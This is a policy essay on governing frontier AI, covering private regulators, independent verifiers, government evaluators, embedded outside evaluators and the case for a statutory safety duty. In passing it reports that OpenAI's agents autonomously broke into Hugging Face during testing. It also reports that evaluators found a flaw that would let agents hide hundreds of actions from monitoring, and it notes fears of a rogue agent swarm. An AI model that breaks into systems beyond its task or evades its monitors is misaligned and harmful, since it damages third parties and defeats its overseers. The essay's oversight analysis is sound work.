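In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would decide what results it wanted and license several private regulators, each with its own methods of achieving them. Every developer would have to choose one of these regulators and follow its rules, but could switch to another that was cheaper or more efficient. The regulators could inspect their clients and penalize violations, perhaps with the help of AI.

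Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adapts the idea so that developers join by choice:

1. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses private bodies that have the necessary skill and are independent of the industry.
2. Each body publishes its own safety and security standards.
3. The body audits each developer that joins once a year, and certifies it if it meets the standards.
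4. A certified developer gains protection from tort suits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. It loses the protection if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the body withdraws the certificate.
5. The commission periodically reviews each body and can revoke its licence for negligence.

Ball defends the protection by comparing AI to the telephone. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and he thinks a developer likewise can't pay for everything people do with its models. The comparison is imperfect because a model, unlike a phone line, may write the fraudster's words.

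The protection would not cover harm from a developer's own use of a model, so Hugging Face could still sue over the July attack. But if a criminal used a certified model to shut down a hospital, an injured patient would get nothing from a developer that had been merely careless. Ball is open to weaker versions, such as limiting the protection to incidents with less than $500 million in property damage.

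The offer might not attract many developers. Victims of misuse already struggle to prove that a particular model caused their injury, and a developer that expects few successful suits would gain little from protection against them. It would also gain little extra protection against the worst disasters, because it can't lose more than it owns.

Hadfield and Clark's scheme and Ball's both let developers choose their private regulator, so a regulator could win clients by being lenient. Ball's main safeguard against this is that revoking a regulator's licence would remove the protection from every developer it had certified, including those that had done nothing wrong. That would give developers a reason to avoid lax regulators.

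That reason might not be strong enough. Suppose a lenient body saves a developer $20 million a year, and losing the protection would cost it $500 million (both figures invented). If the body has a 1% chance of losing its licence each year, the expected loss is only $5 million, so the developer still prefers the lenient body. It would prefer a stricter one only if the yearly chance exceeded 4%. The commission might also hesitate to revoke the licence of a body that covered most of the industry.

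The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire an IVO. To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, and it would have to report its sources of funding. The Commerce Department would have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified fell short of the bill's standard, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This exception would give an IVO a good reason to report problems.

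Fathom, the non-profit that promotes independent verification, expects competition to improve the IVOs' methods. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, argues that no developer wants an IVO with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. But developers might avoid a strict IVO for the same commercial reasons, unless lenient IVOs faced a credible threat of losing their licences. That threat would be credible only if officials could recognize a bad assessment before a disaster exposed it, so the government would still need many of the experts it hoped to do without.

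### What government evaluators can do

Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, questions whether the United States needs private assessors. Private assessors make sense when officials face more assessments than they can handle, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government evaluators would not depend on a developer for fees and could use classified knowledge about weapons. She accepts that some private help might become necessary as the number of models grows.

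CAISI would need new legal powers and more money to do this work. Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, for fiscal year 2024. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026 would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI. If we assume, purely for illustration, that each specialist costs $500,000 a year including support, $10 million would pay for 20 people and $100 million for 200.

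Khan expects salaries and classified computer systems to strain the budget more than the computing needed for the tests. CAISI would also have to recruit people from the developers it examines, so she recommends rules on conflicts of interest and on how soon staff can move between CAISI and those developers.

Britain invested earlier, announcing £100 million in 2023 for a taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute wrote that it had tested more than 30 models and had found ways around the safeguards of every system it examined, though some newer ones took hours instead of minutes. This is good evidence that a government can hire people who find serious weaknesses, but much weaker evidence that government testing makes releases safer, because the institute can't order a company to fix anything.

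OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that CAISI should have to evaluate the most capable models before release, once it had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan warns that the evaluation requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest.

Suppose CAISI can complete one evaluation a month and has a 30-day deadline. If three competitors submit models in the same week, two could reach the public without a completed evaluation. But with no deadline, an understaffed agency could hold up a safe model indefinitely. Khan suggests giving CAISI enough money to keep up, or a limited extension when it falls behind. An extension would at least let officials finish examining a model that already worried them.

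### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI each promised to embed outside evaluators in his company with roughly the access of an employee. Evaluators with that access can watch training and question engineers, so they may find problems that no test of a finished model would reveal.

According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research had already found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial that summer, from 21 July to 11 August. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI later said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public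 got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions.

A dispute soon arose over who would control publication. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish their main findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports. The difficulty is partly genuine, because a detail about how a company trains its models can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger.

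Anthropic has given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish its findings without approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access still need permission to publish.

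Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, Faculty, was less independent. Faculty is part of the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic pays it directly for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has publicly opposed such ties. Because of that joint business, a harsh report could cost Accenture much more than one evaluation contract.

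On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, which the blogger thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether the company would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in one large training run, a narrower task than it had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire is studying the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

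thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read the company's internal messages on Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October also consider the agreements a retreat. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whatever the reason, employees may now be more guarded when an evaluator asks them a question.

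None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety framework, as the Illinois audits will have to.

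## Should frontier AI developers be under a statutory safety duty?

Outside evaluators need a standard to check a developer against, and developers currently write most of that standard themselves. California already requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and New York and Illinois soon will. The question for Congress in December 2026 is whether to add a national duty, and whether it should require developers to limit the danger as well as describe it. President Trump does not want such a law, although several heads of the companies it would cover do.

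### The calls to slow down

Pressure first built inside the companies. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, some OpenAI researchers signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes one of them, Leo Gao, who compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. He thought survival depended on agreeing to slow the race. On 9 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation. The Business Times' *The only guardrail AI needs is a ‘high IQ’ president, Trump says* reports that one of his reasons was that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

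That same day, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety rules. Three days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry to slow down. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of that time. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a swarm of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind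 and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that developers should slow down.

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists its elements:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
- independent safety tests, with a government power to block models that fail
- outside evaluators embedded in each company
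- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances further

Anthropic had by then delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. On the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But they also praised competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

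Some legislators want to go further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until a federal regulator has written safety rules. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. A ban would also require most of the same oversight as a safety duty, since someone would have to test models to find out which ones it covered.

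Some AI companies have asked for regulation. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them, and Vice-President JD Vance said that he felt "a little bit weird" about the requests. A common suspicion is that the companies want rules that large companies can afford and challengers can't. Fortune (2026) raised this possibility in August, after OpenAI had asked California to make the state's frontier AI law stricter. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing the race.

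Some of the companies' requests would clearly burden them. Lehane wants to require developers to notify any organization whose protected systems their models break into during testing, a rule that would have applied to OpenAI itself in July. He would also exempt startups. But critics found the bill that Anthropic circulated privately in the autumn much weaker than the company's public position. The requests are therefore weak evidence of whether any particular bill is good. They make it harder to argue that a duty would be unworkable, though, because the companies that know most about the work expect to be able to comply.

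### What a developer stands to lose, and what it knows

Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, argues that AI companies need stronger incentives to avoid harming people and critical infrastructure (MeriTalk, *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*). The same externality argument applied to the fertilizer store in West, Texas.

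WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told Amodei and Altman that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. If he is right, the developers already have a strong financial reason to be careful, and they could slow down without a new law.

Sacks may well be right about an attack that does a few billion dollars of damage and has identifiable victims. But a developer can't lose more than it owns, and the botnet that Amodei fears would spread its damage over millions of people, few of whom could prove which model was responsible. The externality argument supports a statutory duty mainly for the largest disasters, since better liability rules might work as well for smaller ones.

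Sacks also told the developers, "I don't see what you see in the lab," and concluded that the decision to slow down was theirs. But outsiders' inability to see what developers see is also one of the best arguments for a duty. Amodei writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well people can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer is "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. All of this happens before anyone outside the company has seen the model.

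A follower of the economist Friedrich Hayek would object that decisions should be made by whoever has the relevant knowledge, and that officials who lack it will order the wrong precautions. This is a fair objection to a government telling a developer how to train its models, but it is less persuasive against a duty to disclose what the developer knows. Knowing about a danger also doesn't give a company a reason to act on it if acting would drive away customers.

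However, a duty only to publish may not produce much information. Bullock points out that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices in cursory, general terms, and that California has no realistic way to require more. The information argument therefore supports a disclosure duty with a minimum standard of quality, or a safety case that an official can send back.

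### A race between two firms

Suppose two developers, A and B, have each trained a new model. Each can be careful and test its model fully, or go fast and release it now. The table shows what each firm gains, with A's figure first. The numbers are invented and leave out any harm to the public.

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A goes fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

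If B is careful, A gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 2 by going fast and 1 by being careful. So A goes fast whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. They end up with 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one that kept two firms from sharing their security warnings.

Now suppose a law imposes a penalty of 2 on any firm that goes fast.

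| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A goes fast | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Being careful now earns a firm one point more than being careless, whatever the other firm does. So both firms are careful, neither incurs the penalty, and each earns 3 instead of 2. A developer could therefore sincerely ask for a law that would punish it for carelessness, since the law would also apply to its rival.

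If the penalty is certain, anything above 1 point is enough to deter firms from going fast. If officials catch only half the firms that do, the penalty has to exceed 2 points. If one point were worth $500 million, even a certain fine would have to be more than $500 million, but California's maximum is $1 million per violation. A power to block the model would work better at that scale, because it would take away the gain from going fast.

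Amodei believes developers can change one another's incentives without a law, through what he calls a "race to the top." When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

His idea fits into the same table. Suppose that when one firm is careful and the other fast, staff and customers worth 1.5 points leave the fast firm for the careful one. Each firm then gets 2.5. A firm now does better by being careful, whether its rival is careful (3 against 2.5) or fast (2.5 against 2), so no penalty is needed. But if the staff and customers who move are worth only half a point, both firms still go fast, so the outcome depends on whether a good reputation is worth more than the head start.

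Amodei calls these effects very strong, but he also wants Congress to impose a speed limit, so he presumably doubts that they are strong enough now. Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause, citing less careful competitors, which also suggests that they are not. Competitive pressure seems to me the best argument for a statutory duty, because it affects even a developer whose staff all want to be careful.

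The case for a statutory duty depends on the law reaching every serious competitor. Suppose the penalty applies to developer A but not to developer B, which is in another country. B still gains by going fast, so it does. A then gets 1 if it is careful and 0 if it goes fast, so it is careful. Without the law, each would have had 2. With it, A gets 1 and B gets 4, so the law has made A careful but put its foreign rival ahead.

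### Who should decide?

Karpf, who often analyzes technology executives' manifestos, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but disagrees about who should stop it. He thinks that a few unconstrained companies competing for market share and investors' money will lead to the worst outcomes, and that people should take Amodei's warnings seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power. This argument would hold even if every developer were competent and honest, because a company that accepts a 1% chance of a catastrophe imposes that risk on people who never agreed to it and can't vote out its board.

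Lehane writes that frontier laboratories now largely set their own rules, and he wants democratically accountable standards to replace this "private governance".

One could reply that elected politicians have already decided. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who answers to voters, said in September that he would like technology companies to take the lead in making AI safer. A legislature that chooses to leave a risk alone is also exercising public authority. But it can only choose well if it knows what the risk is, and the companies hold most of the evidence. Congress therefore needs at least enough disclosure from them to know what it is declining to regulate.

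Polls suggest that Americans want more regulation of AI than Congress has enacted. In a spring 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology think tank, about 80% of respondents preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer such rules. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 58% were more worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% were more worried that it would go too far.

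Both polls predate the incidents of 2026, and neither included a question about a duty on frontier developers in particular. Gallup also presented slower development as the tradeoff for the rules, which would not noticeably harm most respondents.

The wording of a poll can reverse its result. In 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, the state's Chamber of Commerce commissioned a poll in which respondents were told that the bill could bring heavy fines for small startups that disobeyed state bureaucrats, and might drive companies and jobs out of California. More respondents opposed the bill than supported it. Pollsters for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, described the same bill as a way to prevent catastrophes and found large majorities in favour. Most respondents had presumably never heard of the bill and were reacting to the description.

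More recent evidence is limited. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia told a panel in December that public support for compulsory audits appeared strong in his state, Keith reports, but he gave no figures. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports a view that voters in the midterm elections showed they were "unhappy about AI", but they may have been unhappy about jobs or electricity bills rather than safety. Most Americans would probably accept a safety duty, but it is unclear which one they want.

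### Objections to any new duty

Some critics would object to any new duty on developers, however Congress wrote it.

Trump argued on 14 September that existing law is enough. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" he wrote, adding that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also claimed that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things (Associated Press, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, similarly argued that companies can voluntarily pause and pace their work if they feel out of control.

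This year's events give Trump some support. In June the Commerce Department got Anthropic's newest models taken offline immediately, without any AI statute, and California later sued OpenAI under general law. The White House has also been consistent on this. According to Broadband Breakfast, the Utah bill that the White House "categorically" opposed in February would mainly have required safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

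But the existing powers fit AI badly. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and it is unclear who had that intention when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on their own. Bullock describes the June order as a heavy-handed improvisation that relied on legally questionable powers not designed for AI and gave the company no due process. The existing powers let officials react once they have noticed a danger, but don't require developers to look for dangers or prepare for them.

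Bullock adds that if AI becomes a serious threat to national security, the federal government will have to regulate it, and an agency can't acquire the necessary expertise in a few months. Congress would have to start building that expertise well before the emergency. I find this more convincing than the complaint about legal authority, because a president in a crisis can usually find some authority to act but can't train a staff in time.

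**One objection is that a duty would help China.** Johnson said that "if Congress just races in" with rules, "we will lose the race to China". Trump's version was "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" China is the foreign rival from the two-firm game. This objection deserves the most attention because American law can't penalize a Chinese laboratory for going fast.

How much a duty would help China depends on how much it slows American developers. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his November essay. A 90-day wait before a new model may work on its successor would use up between a quarter and half of that lead, and each later generation would use up more. The real delay would be shorter, because people and older models could continue the research during the wait.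 Even so, the rule could not last many generations unless China also slowed down or fell further behind for other reasons.

Many other duties would take almost no time. Reporting a break-in to the government within 72 hours, for example, wouldn't delay the next model. A duty to guard model weights would protect the American lead, since a thief who copied them would save China years of work. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei's September plan also included stronger protection against theft and restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Senate Majority Leader John Thune has said that Congress could put guardrails around the gravest threats without harming America's position in the race.

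Beijing does not seem to think an American slowdown would benefit China, either. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which attacked Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. This is weak evidence, because the newspaper would probably have attacked any American plan.

The case for a federal duty also depends on which danger in the AI race matters most. If each careless developer adds its own chance of a disaster, having one is safer than having two, even if the remaining one is Chinese. But a duty that causes the United States to lose its lead could do more harm than it prevents if the main danger is an authoritarian government getting the most powerful AI first. People who agree on the size of every risk in the laboratory can therefore still disagree about a federal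 duty. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI scientist who signed the July petition, worries that the fear of falling behind will lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

**The law should regulate how AI is used, not how it is developed.** Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's Brain research team, made this case against SB 1047 in 2024. He argued that it makes more sense to regulate products that contain an electric motor, such as blenders, dialysis machines and guided bombs, than to regulate the motor itself. The maker of a general-purpose model can't foresee everything people will do with it, but a person who uses it to commit fraud knows what they are doing and has broken existing law.

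Holding users rather than developers responsible seems right for most harms. A hospital that lets a model choose drug doses, for example, knows its patients, and the developer doesn't. But no penalty will deter a terrorist who expects to die in the attack. The developer can still refuse to help him, and as Amodei argues, whether a model can help build a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards.

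The principle also does not protect developers in the cases that caused the most alarm in 2026. OpenAI was testing its own agents when they attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI was the user. A law that regulated only uses would still have to cover what a developer does with its models internally.

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June, nearly reverses Ng's rule. He wants binding rules for frontier models themselves and worries more about over-regulating their uses. New drugs, for example, typically take seven or eight years to get through American and European regulators, and he fears this system would become backlogged if AI produced many more drugs.

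### Objections to particular designs

Other objections are strong against some duties and weak against others, so a legislator could meet them by changing the bill.

**One objection is that nobody knows what standard to set.** Amodei held this view of earlier proposals. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws first, to gather evidence for stricter ones.

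By June 2026 he thought the evidence existed. He proposed compulsory tests, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's, for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. But AI inspectors would lack the decades of crash investigations that aviation inspectors draw on. Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA suggests borrowing from established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, which would at least give auditors something objective to measure.

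Poor evidence about the risk is a very strong objection to a fixed limit, such as a maximum yearly chance of catastrophe, because nobody could tell whether a developer had met it. It is a weaker objection to a general duty of reasonable care. British employers have had a similar duty since 1974, although their regulator still has no formula for it. But under a general duty, a judge or an official still has to decide the hard cases with the same poor evidence, and the developer has to guess the outcome. Putting the burden of proof on the developer is a reasonable response, because the developer can do the most to improve the evidence.

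**Compliance protects the largest companies.** Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, objected to Amodei's November plan, arguing that rules only large laboratories can afford to follow let those laboratories write the rules and keep others out. Schruers argues that inconsistent state requirements cost smaller businesses the most and may drive some services out of a state.

Good estimates of the cost of a frontier duty are hard to find. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that a company making high-risk AI applications might spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. A frontier developer would have to do much more, including tests of dangerous capabilities that may take skilled staff months.

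Suppose, for illustration, that a duty costs each developer $10 million a year. The FRONTIER Act's second tier starts at $1 billion of AI spending over three years, or about $333 million a year, so the smallest developer in that tier would spend an extra 3%. A developer at the threshold of the top tier spends ten times as much and would pay an extra 0.3%. A startup below the computing threshold would pay nothing. The duty would therefore do little to stop new companies from starting, but it could make it harder for a mid-sized developer to catch up with the leaders. Congress could reduce this effect by charging fees in proportion to revenue and paying for the government's tests itself.

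Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, said the audits and data-sharing in the June draft bill from Obernolte and Trahan could put trade secrets at risk. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) also quotes Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, who replied that going without outside verification is the greater risk. Confidentiality rules can reduce the danger of a leak, but they also limit what the public is told.

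A safety duty is harder to meet for developers that publish their model weights. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned in 2024 that SB 1047 would harm open-source work by making developers responsible for versions of their models that other people had altered. These developers also can't shut down copies they don't control, monitor the people using them or fix jailbreaks in them. A law that requires any of those things for as long as a model is in use therefore prohibits publishing the weights, even if Congress didn't intend it to.

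Lehane says that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name", and observes that most open models compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier. A high threshold would exempt those models. The law could require thorough testing before publication of any open model that did reach the frontier, and judge the developer by what it could have known at the time. If the tests found that the model could help someone make a biological weapon substantially more than other available sources could, I don't see how any real safety duty could let the developer publish it. Supporters of a duty should admit that preventing such releases is a drawback.

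**Officials could abuse a power to block models.** According to Freedom Bunker, Le Pogam also complained that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but ignores whether people could trust regulators with the power to shut it down. That is a little unfair, because the June essay asks for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. But the worry has a basis. Associated Press reports that the Pentagon has tried to label Anthropic's models a security risk, and Trump's September post defending his power over AI companies ended with a warning to "Traitors, and Leakers".

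However, a government that wants to punish a developer can already do so, as the June order showed. A law that specified the grounds for blocking a model, put a time limit on each order and let the company go to court could give developers more protection than they have now. In September senators were discussing a right to challenge a blocked release in federal court, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Such a law would protect developers only if its procedure replaced the improvised ones, because otherwise officials could choose whichever suited them.

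Courts are also slow by the standards of this industry. A developer that wins its case after three months has still lost three months of sales, which may be enough for an official who wants to hurt it. This is a good reason to require strong evidence before an order blocking a release and to keep such orders short. But a law can impose a safety duty without giving anyone the power to block releases, by requiring careful testing and prompt reports.

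**Disclosure duties may compel speech.** The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed a state to make advertisers disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services. It was much stricter with California in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), ruling against a law that made anti-abortion pregnancy centres post notices telling women where the state offered abortions.

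NetChoice used this argument successfully in 2024, when the federal appeals court that covers California agreed that the state probably could not make online businesses write reports on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material, because it thought this forced companies to give opinions on a contested subject. A developer could make the same argument against having to write a safety framework, in which it must explain how it assesses catastrophic risks that some experts consider imaginary.

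This objection is weaker against a frontier law than against the children's law. The children's law was about harmful content, which is mostly speech, while a frontier law is about break-ins, thefts and weapons. Chemical plants have to analyse possible accidents and share the results, and few people regard that as censorship. How a court would treat a frontier framework is still uncertain. Congress could lower the legal risk by asking for facts, such as test results, dates and descriptions of incidents, and by having developers send their more speculative assessments to officials in confidence. The government would still compel the report, but it wouldn't make the company argue in public for a view it rejects.

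A substantive duty raises less of this problem, because an order to secure a computer network regulates conduct rather than speech. A duty that restricts publishing model weights is again the exception, because some courts have treated source code as protected speech. It is unsettled whether weights, which are files of numbers that few people could read, would receive the same protection.
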